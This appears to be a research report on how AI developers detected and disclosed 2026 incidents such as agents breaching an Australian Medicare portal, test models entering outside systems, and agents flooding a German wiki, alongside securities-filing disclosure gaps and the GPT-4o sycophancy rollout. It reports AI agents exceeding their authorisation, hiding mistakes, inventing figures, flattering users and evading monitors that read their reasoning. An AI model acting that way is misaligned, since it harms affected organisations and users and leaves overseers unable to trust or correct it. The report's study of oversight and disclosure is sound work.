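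The prime minister's office, the National Office of Cyber Security and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. Officials were not confident they knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September, according to WSVN's *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*. Two days later, after a phone call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Albanese announced the breach. He said the company had taken "way too long" and had notified the government in an unacceptable way.

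The Australian government was responsible for part of the two-week delay between the email and the announcement. The tabled messages show that government staff worried that OpenAI might go public before they were ready. They also had a good reason to wait, since Services Australia was still securing the system and an early announcement could have drawn other attackers to it. But this does not excuse the four weeks before the email, when OpenAI knew about the weakness but had not told the agency that could fix it.

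OpenAI later apologised for waiting to finish its investigation before disclosing the incidents, in a statement quoted at length in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI's review had found activity affecting four Australian public bodies, although the material downloaded from one of them seems to have already been public.

Despite the long wait, the first account was unreliable. In the September email, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords and access keys. The later statement lists credentials among what the model retrieved from Services Australia. OpenAI may have learned more in the meantime, or it may have used the word in two senses. Either way, the agency had reason to want the technical briefing sooner.

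The government's inquiry will consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges. It will also examine why Australia's own systems failed to detect the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

### Most of the delay came before discovery

Three of the cases have enough dates to divide the delay into stages:

| Incident | Event to discovery | Discovery to telling the affected party | Telling the affected party to publication |
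|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | 14 days |
| Earliest of Anthropic's three breaches | 85 to 114 days | 3 days | 3 days |
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 72 days | 9 days | 2 days |

The Philadelphia police complained of a "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The delay was closer to 12 weeks, but Anthropic itself did not know about the tip until the last nine days. A rule requiring companies to report incidents within days of discovering them would therefore have made little difference in Philadelphia. It would have helped more in Australia, where at least a third of the delay came after discovery.

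Such a rule could also discourage companies from looking for problems, for the same reason that heavy penalties for known problems can. If a company never read its logs, its reporting deadline would never begin. To shorten the longest stage, governments would have to require monitoring as well as reporting.

Companies could have detected these incidents earlier. Anthropic has acknowledged that monitoring the logs in real time would have helped it detect its three breaches sooner. OpenAI has said that its current monitoring would have caught the Medicare breach and alerted staff at once, though that is easy to claim once an incident is known. Anthropic did test several of its newer monitors on its own incidents. It found that one type would have missed the breach that concerned it most, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

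The discovery dates, which the developers supplied, are also open to question. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic whether anyone there or at Irregular, the company that built the tests, had seen unusual network traffic before 23 July. The office complained that Anthropic had not answered this question when first asked on 10 August. If someone had seen warning signs in June, for example, part of what looks like late detection would really be late reporting, though nothing in the public record shows that anyone did.

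### Why companies waited after they knew

Both companies have cited the amount of material they had to search. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said that its review covered 50 petabytes of data and that AI flagged items for people to examine, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*. After learning that its first search had missed some test runs, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had a model review the 9.2 million flagged.

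Searches this large explain why a company might find an old incident late, but they don't explain well why it would then stay silent. OpenAI could have warned Services Australia in August while it continued searching. Anthropic had already published the three incidents it knew about by the time of its second search, which was far larger than its first.

Waiting for a complete investigation is easier to defend, because early accounts can be wrong. On 30 July, six days after finding its three breaches, Anthropic described them as closer to operational failures than to model failures. The models had written in their reasoning that they believed they were in a simulation. By September, Anthropic had concluded that this reasoning was biased and that the models had behaved recklessly. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed, and that it had done so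 partly because it wanted to disclose quickly.

A reader who saw only the July post would therefore have formed too favourable a view of the models. But the organisations whose systems Anthropic's models had entered still benefited from hearing within days, because they needed to know about the intrusion and what to repair, whatever the reason for it. Anthropic could have published the facts in July without settling on an explanation.

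Lehane said that some countries want OpenAI to analyse an incident in depth before approaching them, while others want to be told as soon as OpenAI knows of one. A company could satisfy both by sending a short warning immediately and a full report later. OpenAI now promises to contact affected organisations in Singapore immediately once it is "confident" that an incident has occurred, but it still decides when it is confident. It has set no deadline and is waiting to see whether the government will.

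Companies also had no agreed recipient for such warnings. Anthropic had trouble reaching one of the three organisations its models had breached. Lehane said that AI incidents need norms similar to the industry's existing standards for reporting software vulnerabilities. But this is a weak excuse in the Medicare case, because Australia had a national cyber security office and an AI safety institute, and the breach was serious enough to justify calling either.

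The United States began setting up reporting channels only in October. After the visa applications came to light, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force said companies must disclose incidents immediately, though PJ Media notes that it specified no penalties. A few days later, the force put a senior defence official in charge of designing a reporting process (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Three federal agencies also published voluntary guidance, with channels for reporting incidents and near-misses.

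Fear of punishment may also have contributed to delays. Hoefer notes that plaintiffs and prosecutors can also use a candid report, and Timothy Laseter, a business professor whom Buie-Moltz interviewed, worries that companies will hide problems to avoid punishment. Neither offers evidence that such fear delayed any of the 2026 disclosures.

### OpenAI's disclosure scheme

On 5 September, OpenAI promised to set rules for disclosing misbehaviour by its models. Outside researchers had just described an episode on a German wiki that the company had kept to itself, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI published the voluntary rules on 16 September in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, along with six reports.

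ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes OpenAI as conceding that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". The company had often waited to combine several cases in one report, or had put them in the system card for a new model.

Under the scheme, any employee can flag a possible case. Safety and alignment staff then investigate and decide whether to publish it. A case can qualify even if it caused no harm and is not part of a wider pattern, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes three tracks with different deadlines:

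| Type of case | Target for publication |
|---|---|
| Ready for disclosure | 6 business days |
| Needs a minor investigation | 12 business days |
| Needs a larger investigation, for example because OpenAI may have to notify someone outside the company | None |

The most serious cases therefore have no deadline. OpenAI said the attack on Hugging Face would have gone on the slow track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The Medicare breach presumably would have too, because it affected an outside organisation. If a 12-day target had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have had to publish by 28 August, almost two weeks before it emailed Services Australia.

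The six reports cover models that hid mistakes, invented financial figures, shared information in places they were not supposed to use, or uploaded files without permission. According to The Indian Express, one upload took place in October 2025 and another in April 2026, so the public learned of the first about eleven months later and the second about five months later. OpenAI described all six as behaviour it had observed in the previous six months, so it may have noticed the October upload long after it happened.

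The Medicare breach was not among the six, although OpenAI had known about it for five weeks and had emailed Services Australia six days earlier. Leaving it out was probably right, because the agency had confirmed the vulnerability only the day before. Lehane has since said that when OpenAI finds an affected organisation in its continuing review, it lets the organisation decide whether to be named, and publishes a general account if it chooses not to be. But readers of the six reports could easily have thought they were seeing the worst of what OpenAI had found.

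There appears to be no public record of how many cases employees have flagged since September, how many OpenAI decided not to publish, or how often it has met its deadlines. Without those figures, outsiders can't tell whether a month with no new reports means the models behaved well or investigators set cases aside.

### Why these cases do not give a rate

Dividing the number of incidents by the number of runs a company searched doesn't show how safe its models are, because the result depends on which runs it included. Anthropic's first search found six runs with unauthorised access among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Its larger search found seven among 481 million transcripts, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower because Anthropic added a huge number of transcripts, many of them from work unrelated to hacking, and not because the models had become safer.

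A more useful figure would count only the runs in which a model had a real opportunity to break into something, such as those in hacking tests mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic has not published that figure. It would still be a poor guide to ordinary use, because the models in these tests had instructions to attack a target and ran without some of the usual safeguards.

The number of incidents is also uncertain, because it depends on how hard a company looks and what it counts. Anthropic first looked for breaches as serious as those it had reported in July, then widened its search to minor cases, which partly explains the additional incidents it published in October. OpenAI warned that its six reports describe individual instances and don't indicate how often such behaviour occurs. In one of them, it counted 27 cases in which a model had edited its own working summaries, but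 whether that is many or few depends on how many summaries OpenAI checked.

Comparing companies is even less reliable. Anthropic has four of the table's eight rows, more than any other developer, but it has also described the largest search. A company with one row or none may have safer models, or it may not have looked for incidents.

The delays also distort any count of recent incidents. At the end of September, this table would have left out the visa applications and the false murder tip, although they had already happened. Incidents with short delays enter the record first, so the average delay among known cases is probably too low, and the latest months will tend to look safer than they were.

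## Comparing company disclosures with independent records

Most of the discovery dates in the incident chronologies came from the developers. Researchers can avoid relying on a developer's account by starting from a record the developer doesn't control, such as a website's edit history, an archive of web requests or a database of news reports. They use this record to work out what happened, then check how much of that the developer had disclosed. The comparison can show that a disclosure was incomplete, but usually not why.

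### Agents on a German wiki

In late August 2026, Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, an AI researcher, were searching the web for signs of unauthorised agent activity. They found thousands of posts on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit but that people had edited only about 20 times in ten years. The posts were apparently by OpenAI agents sharing answers to timed research questions. According to *Nobody's monitoring caught OpenAI's German wiki breakout* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI already knew about the incident but had not disclosed it.

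Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say*, reported more than 15,000 edits. The researchers now count about 18,000 posts, including some on other sites. Most of them date from a single week in June:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents try to edit a different public wiki |
| 24 May | Agents make their first successful post on DseWiki |
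| 16 June | Activity jumps, and agents make about 13,000 edits over the next seven days |
| 21 June | Visitors from OpenAI's network addresses first view the pages |
| 22 June | The agents stop posting, except on 1 and 2 July |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish reports on the Hugging Face attack that do not explicitly mention the wiki |
| 4 September | The researchers and Reuters make the incident public |
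| 5 September | OpenAI acknowledges it |

The evidence that OpenAI staff saw the posts comes from the wiki's public visitor logs. Thirteen visiting addresses fell within blocks registered to OpenAI, and the visitors browsed like people rather than software. The researchers attribute another 42 addresses to employees on the weaker evidence that the browsing patterns were very similar.

The agents had posted on 26 of the previous 30 days and stopped a day after the first visit. The researchers infer that OpenAI intervened. The task could have been scheduled to end then, but that would be quite a coincidence. Either way, somebody at OpenAI had apparently opened the pages 75 days before the public heard about them.

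A visit doesn't show how much the visitor understood or whom they told. Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago", according to The Business Times' *OpenAI acknowledges agents’ misuse of German wiki* (2026). A Romanian version of the story, Antena 3's *Cum au evadat în roi agenții AI de la OpenAI*, reports that the company's leaders learned of it only the week before, which may be a mistranslation. Some employees may have known in June while executives found out much later.

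### OpenAI's explanation

Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). OpenAI responded that claims its legal team had "discouraged investigation of the incident" were false (Outlook Business, *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*).

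The denial does not contradict everything the employees said. Lawyers might not have discouraged an investigation even if executives discouraged people from talking about it. But the employees are anonymous, so outsiders cannot judge how much they knew or whether they had a grievance.

OpenAI also complained that Reuters and the researchers had refused to let it read the report before publication. It said the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack and would not have belonged in a report on it. This is a reasonable defence of the August report, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI published nothing about the wiki elsewhere. In its statement of 5 September, OpenAI said the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, but did not say when it had learned of the incident.

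OpenAI may have told regulators before it told the public. On 7 September, the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when the report arrived. If it arrived before 4 September, the Commission knew about an incident that OpenAI was keeping from the public; otherwise, the Commission may have learned of the incident from the press. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of the US Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer.

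Once the wiki was public, other people knew what to look for. By 10 September, six independent investigations had found that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten other undisclosed sites, according to The Express Tribune's *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026). Andrew Yoon, a researcher at the nonprofit CivAI, identified 18. Reuters described this activity as closer to spam than to hacking.

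Comparing the investigators' lists could give a rough idea of how many sites remain undiscovered. Suppose one team found 18 sites and another found 12, with six on both lists. The second team would have found a third of the first team's sites. If the searches were independent, it would also have found about a third of all the sites, so the total would be about 36. The real total would probably be higher, because teams that search for the same usernames tend to find the same sites.

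### Earlier activity in web records

OpenAI's account of the run-up to the Hugging Face attack went back only to 8 May, according to Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, found signs of similar agent activity about two months earlier. It used records from urlquery.net, a security service that scans web addresses and publishes many of the results. The agents had sent requests through the service, which left a public record of what they were trying to reach.

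In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) identified about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents. The earliest scan they are fairly confident about dates from 6 March, when an agent was looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics. They also found bursts of requests in November 2025 for Thai government data and theme park statistics. These requests were simpler, and the researchers are less sure that the same agents made them.

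The link between the March request and OpenAI is indirect. OpenAI has confirmed that the agents on the wiki were its own. From mid-April, urlquery.net recorded thousands of requests for many of the same data sources those agents used, and these requests fell sharply on the same day as the wiki activity. Unrelated operators would be unlikely to stop on the same day. The March request used the same technique as the later requests, but it has no matching stop date, so the evidence that it came from OpenAI is weaker.

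The records also show attempts to break into three public data providers while the agents were doing ordinary research tasks: the University of New Mexico's digital library, the website Data USA and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Cable and colleagues linked the last two to the wiki agents through shared targets, methods and timing, but could not directly link the first. They found no sign that any attempt had succeeded, but urlquery.net also allows private scans, which they could not see.

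Similar activity continued until at least 16 September, almost a month after OpenAI announced stricter controls on its unreleased models. This would mean the controls had not fully worked only if OpenAI's agents were responsible, and Transluce's records don't show whether they were.

### Tying a trace to a developer

Each clue that investigators use to identify a developer has other possible explanations:

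| Clue | Why it points to OpenAI | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Usernames | About half the accounts on the wiki had names referring to OpenAI | Anyone can choose such a name |
| Cloud provider | 98.5% of the agents' DseWiki edits came from Microsoft's Azure service, which OpenAI uses | Azure has many other customers |
| Page-fetching tool | ChatGPT's tool usually opened the edited pages within minutes | A customer's agents could use the same tool |
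| Staff visits | People on OpenAI's office network viewed the pages | Staff could be looking at someone else's agents |
| Shared methods and targets | Requests resembled those of agents OpenAI had confirmed as its own | Other agents may solve the same problem in the same way |

The usernames, cloud provider and fetching tool suggest that the agents used OpenAI's models, but not that OpenAI was running them. The wiki researchers gave other reasons to think OpenAI was. More than 3,700 differently named agents had worked on what looked like test questions for six weeks, which would have been expensive for a customer. The agents also did things that the safeguards on OpenAI's public products would probably have blocked. OpenAI's confirmation then made this conclusion much more certain.

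A week after its first report, Transluce published a second, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), based partly on Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive. The report found that agents had sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website on 17 June. More than 10,000 carried a tag beginning with "oai". Almost all the tagged requests matched a question in a public Google benchmark: which of four states had the most school counsellors relative to victims of race-related harassment?

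This is good evidence that the agents were taking a test and had no instructions to attack the department. It is weaker evidence of who ran the test, because anyone can download the benchmark or add a tag. Another 899 requests, sent to Canada's national archives, used similar methods, but the researchers did not confidently attribute them to OpenAI.

An agent's methods are weaker evidence of who ran it when more developers' agents behave alike. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that OpenAI ran an agent, then learns that it used a method found in 80% of OpenAI's runs and 5% of other developers' runs. The chance rises to 94%. If 40% of other developers' runs used the method, the chance would rise only to 67%.

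Investigators who learned what to look for from OpenAI's agents could easily mistake another company's agents for OpenAI's. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* page lists two October cases in which the model and operator are unknown. A third case involves models from MiniMax, GLM and Grok that tried to get round website restrictions during benchmark runs.

Press reports can also misstate a source's attribution. Nolan wrote that Transluce had connected two of the attempted break-ins to the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but Transluce had connected them to the agents on the wiki. OpenAI and the wiki researchers both consider the two groups of agents separate.

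Even a correct attribution does not explain why an agent acted. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) separates evidence that an agent acted from evidence about why it did. Public logs provide evidence of the action, but to study the reasons for it, researchers would need the agents' written reasoning, which OpenAI holds. The logs also cannot show whether OpenAI had found the March activity and kept quiet or had never looked for it, which are different failures in the search-and-report calculation.

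### Incidents matched to securities filings

Web logs can test what one company disclosed about a few events. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) made a much broader comparison, using news-based records of harm to check whether companies had warned investors about the kinds of AI incident that later occurred.

Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must describe their material risks in annual reports and update those descriptions during the year. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold shares. Companies can be legally liable for false or misleading statements in these filings, so they have more reason to be accurate there than in a blog post.

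The study covered 9,001 incidents recorded since 2016 in three public databases, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the AI systems involved. Only 2,230 incidents involved a registered company. Of these, 1,901 had suitable filings from before and after the incident.

A filing written before an incident can't mention it, so the researchers matched incidents to warnings by type of risk, using 24 types such as discrimination, security weaknesses and false information. For example, in November 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned about harmful AI content, so this incident counted as covered. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish media by 60–80%. Alphabet had not warned about that type of harm and did not do so in its next filing, so the incident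 counted as missed.

| | Company had disclosed the risk type before the incident | Company had not |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosed it in the next filing, or reported the incident | 845 (44.5%) | 99 (5.2%) |
| Did neither | 7 (0.4%) | 950 (50.0%) |

Half of the incidents were of a type that the company never disclosed. Companies reported the incident itself in only 33 cases, or 1.7%. When they had already disclosed the risk type, they usually left the wording unchanged or made only general changes. In April 2026, for example, hackers used Meta's AI support assistant to take over Instagram accounts. Meta had warned in January about problems with AI agents, and its next filing revised that warning only in general terms.

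Filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of "system failures", in which an AI system makes an error, breaks down or comes under attack. For "social system harms", such as disinformation, damage to the news media and concentration of power, the figure was only 2%.

The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. When the researchers randomly reassigned risk types among each company's incidents in the same year, companies would, on average, have disclosed the risk type in advance for 54% of system failures and 29% of social system harms. The actual figures were 62% and 1%. The gap was nearly as large when the researchers compared different harms within the same companies.

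### Language models as coders

The language model Claude Opus 5.5 labeled all the incidents and passages, giving a supporting quotation for each label. Claude Sonnet 5.5 independently labeled samples of them. A person also labeled 100 incidents and 100 passages from filings.

The study measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two coders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Opus and the human coder scored 0.92 on incidents and 0.89 on filings. The two models scored 0.88 to 0.90 on an incident's risk type, but as low as 0.66 on which organisation had deployed the system. The human comparison is better evidence of accuracy, because Anthropic makes both models and they may share mistakes.

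Random coding errors would tend to reduce the measured difference between system failures and social system harms, so they are unlikely to have created it. But a systematic error could have created it, for instance if the models usually classified vague warnings about AI as warnings about system failures.

In a further check, Opus and another Claude model examined 94 covered incidents. Each model judged that the filing described the harm in 89 of them. But in about half of these matches, the warning was very general. For example, Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counted as a warning about a chatbot that made things up. Under a stricter standard, companies would therefore have missed more than half of the incidents.

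### Looser matches

A match on 24 risk types may seem too strict. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with seven broad risk domains, and then counted an incident as covered if the company had disclosed any AI harm at all:

| What counted as a match | All incidents missed | System failures missed | Social system harms missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same risk type (24 types) | 50% | 33% | 98% |
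| Same risk domain (7 domains) | 42% | 33% | 58% |
| Any AI harm | 26% | 20% | 33% |

The share of incidents missed falls to 42% with the seven domains and 26% with the loosest rule. The 26% figure is hard to dismiss because in those cases the company had not disclosed any kind of AI harm before or after the incident.

The contrast between types of harm depends much more on the categories used. The gap between social system harms and system failures is 65 percentage points with 24 types, 25 with seven domains and 13 with the loosest rule. The researchers defend the narrow categories because a broad match would count a warning about inaccurate chatbots as a warning about damage to the news media. This is a good reason, but the 2% figure covers only specific warnings. Companies disclosed some AI harm in about two-thirds of these cases.

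Companies have also disclosed more over time. They missed 68% of incidents in 2022 but only 26% in the first half of 2026. Most of the new warnings appeared after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and only 6% of them followed an incident of the same type at the same company within the previous year. Companies seem to have reacted more to general concern about AI than to their own failures.

The share can fall without investors getting better information. A company that listed all 24 risk types every year would miss none, but investors would learn very little from the list. Similarly, companies' cybersecurity warnings predicted later breaches less well after the SEC issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to disclose the risk regardless of how exposed they were.

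### Why investors' interests shape the record

Materiality helps explain which harms companies disclose. If a car with driver-assistance software crashes, the manufacturer may face lawsuits, a recall and lost sales, so investors want to know about the risk. Tesla had disclosed the relevant risk type before 93% of its incidents. If a search engine damages independent journalism, the harm spreads across the public, few people can sue, and the company may lose nothing.

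Consistent with this explanation, the relevant passages for 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents involving AI system safety and failures mentioned harm only to the company, such as fines or lost revenue.

How much a loss matters to investors also depends on the company's size. A $100 million loss is important in a company with $500 million in revenue, but hardly noticeable in one with $400 billion. This may be why Amazon had disclosed the risk type in advance for only eight of its 150 incidents, and Apple for 12 of its 72. A small company could therefore have to disclose a harm that a much larger one could leave out, even if the victims suffered equally.

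The study did not measure what incidents cost companies, so it cannot prove that materiality caused the pattern. Some companies may have left out harms that did affect their finances. The materiality explanation is supported by how often filings covered discrimination and privacy incidents, in which identifiable victims can complain or sue. Filings covered these less often than system failures but far more often than social system harms. Fraud fits the explanation less clearly. Companies missed 42% of fraud incidents, but in most of these someone else misused the system, for example to run scam advertisements on Facebook, and US law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post.

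Companies do not have to disclose immaterial risks, so an incident missing from their filings is not evidence that they broke the law, and the researchers explicitly avoid treating gaps as violations. They suggest that public authorities could make more harms material by fining companies for them. Companies would then probably disclose more harms, unless the fines discouraged them from looking.

### What incident databases leave out

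The databases depend mostly on news coverage. They over-represent large companies and English-speaking countries, and miss incidents that nobody reported. They contain allegations as well as established facts. The German wiki could not have appeared in them in July, when few people outside OpenAI could have known about it.

Many recorded incidents cannot be tied to a company. Misuse and other malicious acts make up 43% of the 9,001 incidents, but almost half of those records name no company that provided or deployed the system. Among the incidents matched to listed companies, malicious acts make up only 8%. The findings therefore describe incidents traceable to listed companies much better than AI harm in general.

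The database's dates are another weakness. The median gap between the start of the harm and the date in the database was 117 days in records that gave both. Treating the database date as the start of an incident would make a company look quicker to disclose than it was, and could credit it with a warning it wrote after the harm began. Allmendinger and colleagues used the start date when they had one. Using database dates throughout lowered the missed share only slightly, to 47%.

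The sample also excludes private companies such as OpenAI, which is linked to more recorded incidents than any registered company except Alphabet. Anthropic was also private, and investors in listed companies would not have found its incidents in the filings studied.

### Anthropic's share-offering document

Anthropic filed its prospectus, known as an S-1, on 26 October 2026. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that risks took up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages. SpaceX's risk section was 38 pages, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

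Page 48 of the prospectus describes the four cases in which Anthropic's models entered other organisations' systems during security tests, according to Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA*. Anthropic disclosed that the sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours and that one model had accessed an individual's personal data. It said it had notified everyone affected, but it did not name them.

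Anthropic had published three of these failures in July and added the fourth in its September assessment, although NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* calls them "previously undisclosed". In the prospectus, Anthropic reported the incidents themselves as well as the general risk, which companies in the securities study rarely did.

A company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has already happened. The SEC has settled cases on those grounds with Facebook, Pearson and Altaba, the former Yahoo. Anthropic's prospectus warns that models could gain access to third-party systems, but it also says that four models had done so. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic cited the incidents as an example of how AI autonomy can go wrong. Anthropic also disclosed that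 Chinese state-sponsored hackers misused Claude Code in 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

The prospectus still has a different emphasis from a safety report. Anthropic told investors that a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet, and that it had found no evidence they were trying to evade human oversight. In September it had also concluded that the models behaved recklessly, which is more worrying. In the risk section, Anthropic repeatedly described safety failures in terms of damage to its business. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company treated problems with its models' behaviour as mostly ordinary and considerably downplayed the danger. This is a judgement about tone, and 93 pages that include warnings of human extinction are not reassuring. But Anthropic wrote the prospectus for investors trying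 to value its shares, and a regulator trying to prevent the next intrusion needs different details.

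## Evidence from inside companies: testimony, documents, interviews and surveys

Before a company can tell a regulator about a danger, the person who noticed it has to tell someone with the authority to disclose it. Public records rarely show where a warning stopped, so outsiders need testimony, internal documents or the company's own account of a mistake to find out.

### What OpenAI's directors did not know

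In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, for being "not consistently candid" with it. Staff threatened to leave en masse, Altman returned within days, and only one of the four directors who had removed him kept a seat. In May 2024, Helen Toner, one of the three who left, said Altman had withheld information from the board for years and in some cases lied to it, Fortune (2024) reported. She also said he had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, according to a second Fortune article (2024).

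*The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book by the journalist Keach Hagey, reports that Altman told the board in winter 2022 that a safety committee OpenAI ran jointly with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. The summary also says Altman did not mention a GPT-4 test that Microsoft had run in India without the committee's approval. Directors who relied on Altman's account of the committee would not have known about either problem.

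More details emerged in spring 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's shift to a for-profit structure. Toner testified that directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, said in a recorded deposition that Altman had wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip the company's internal safety board (Futurism, *Under Oath*). The Verge reported that she had checked this with Jason Kwon, who joined OpenAI as its general counsel.

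A false statement about a safety review is more serious for outsiders than failing to mention a product launch, which is mainly a governance problem. The false statement could put a model into use without anyone having checked for the dangers that a system card is supposed to report.

Most of these witnesses had a stake in the dispute. Toner was defending her decision to remove Altman. Shivon Zilis, a former director who testified that the board had voiced "extreme concern" about how ChatGPT was released, works for Musk's company Neuralink and has four children with him. Murati now runs a competing AI company, but she testified that she had wanted Altman to stay and had pressed the board to justify his removal more fully, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Her support for keeping him makes her more credible on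 the safety board than someone who had wanted him gone. But she called her criticism "completely management related", so her testimony does not establish that the model was dangerous or that Altman meant to hide a danger.

OpenAI announced in March 2024 that the law firm WilmerHale had reviewed the dismissal and attributed it to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety. Toner has also denied that a technical breakthrough had frightened the board. Both statements are compatible with Toner's account, since directors can lose trust in what a chief executive tells them about safety reviews without believing that any particular product is unsafe. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyers used private messages to portray Musk as power-hungry, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). This is a reason to doubt Musk's motives, but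 it has little bearing on what the directors knew.

The jury decided that Musk had sued too late and did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Some of the most damaging statements in court were hypothetical. Musk's lawyer asked an expert on nonprofit governance to assume that a chief executive had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely claimed that it needed none. The expert said that no board could accept this, according to Piedmont Exedra, a local news site.

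Some of the evidence predates the dismissal. *The New Yorker* has described memos compiled by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. The magazine called them "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Both men later founded rival companies, and a memo compiled to make a case against someone can be as selective as testimony. Still, the memos show that senior people had concerns well before the public heard of them.

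### Good metrics and uneasy testers

Sometimes a warning reaches the people in charge, but they give more weight to favourable numbers. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. A week later, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explained how this happened.

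Among other changes, OpenAI had begun training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, the company's usual evaluations looked good, as did an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small number of users trying the new version with those of other users.

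Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process did not test for it. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of the testers' doubts but released it anyway, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

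The A/B test that reassured OpenAI was especially poor evidence because people tend to like flattery, so sycophancy itself could have produced the good result. Suppose one update in five makes a model too flattering, and 90% of those updates do well in an A/B test, compared with 60% of sound ones. A good result would then raise the chance that the update is too flattering from 20% to 27%.

OpenAI's safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, while the company used its tests of problems like deception mainly to track progress. As a result, no test could block a model for encouraging an ordinary user's worst impulses. OpenAI has since promised to let behavioural problems block a release even when the metrics look good.

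The public knew less than the testers did. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance, and it admitted that its release notes contained too little information about the changes. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

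OpenAI's account is credible where it admits fault, because the company could have blamed an unforeseeable technical problem and never mentioned the testers. But OpenAI chose what to include, and it did not say how many testers had doubts, how strongly they objected or who made the decision, so readers cannot judge how clear the warning was.

### Less time to find problems

In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to test its latest models. The report cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers had just days for o3. One current tester called the change "reckless", as quoted in City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests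 in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

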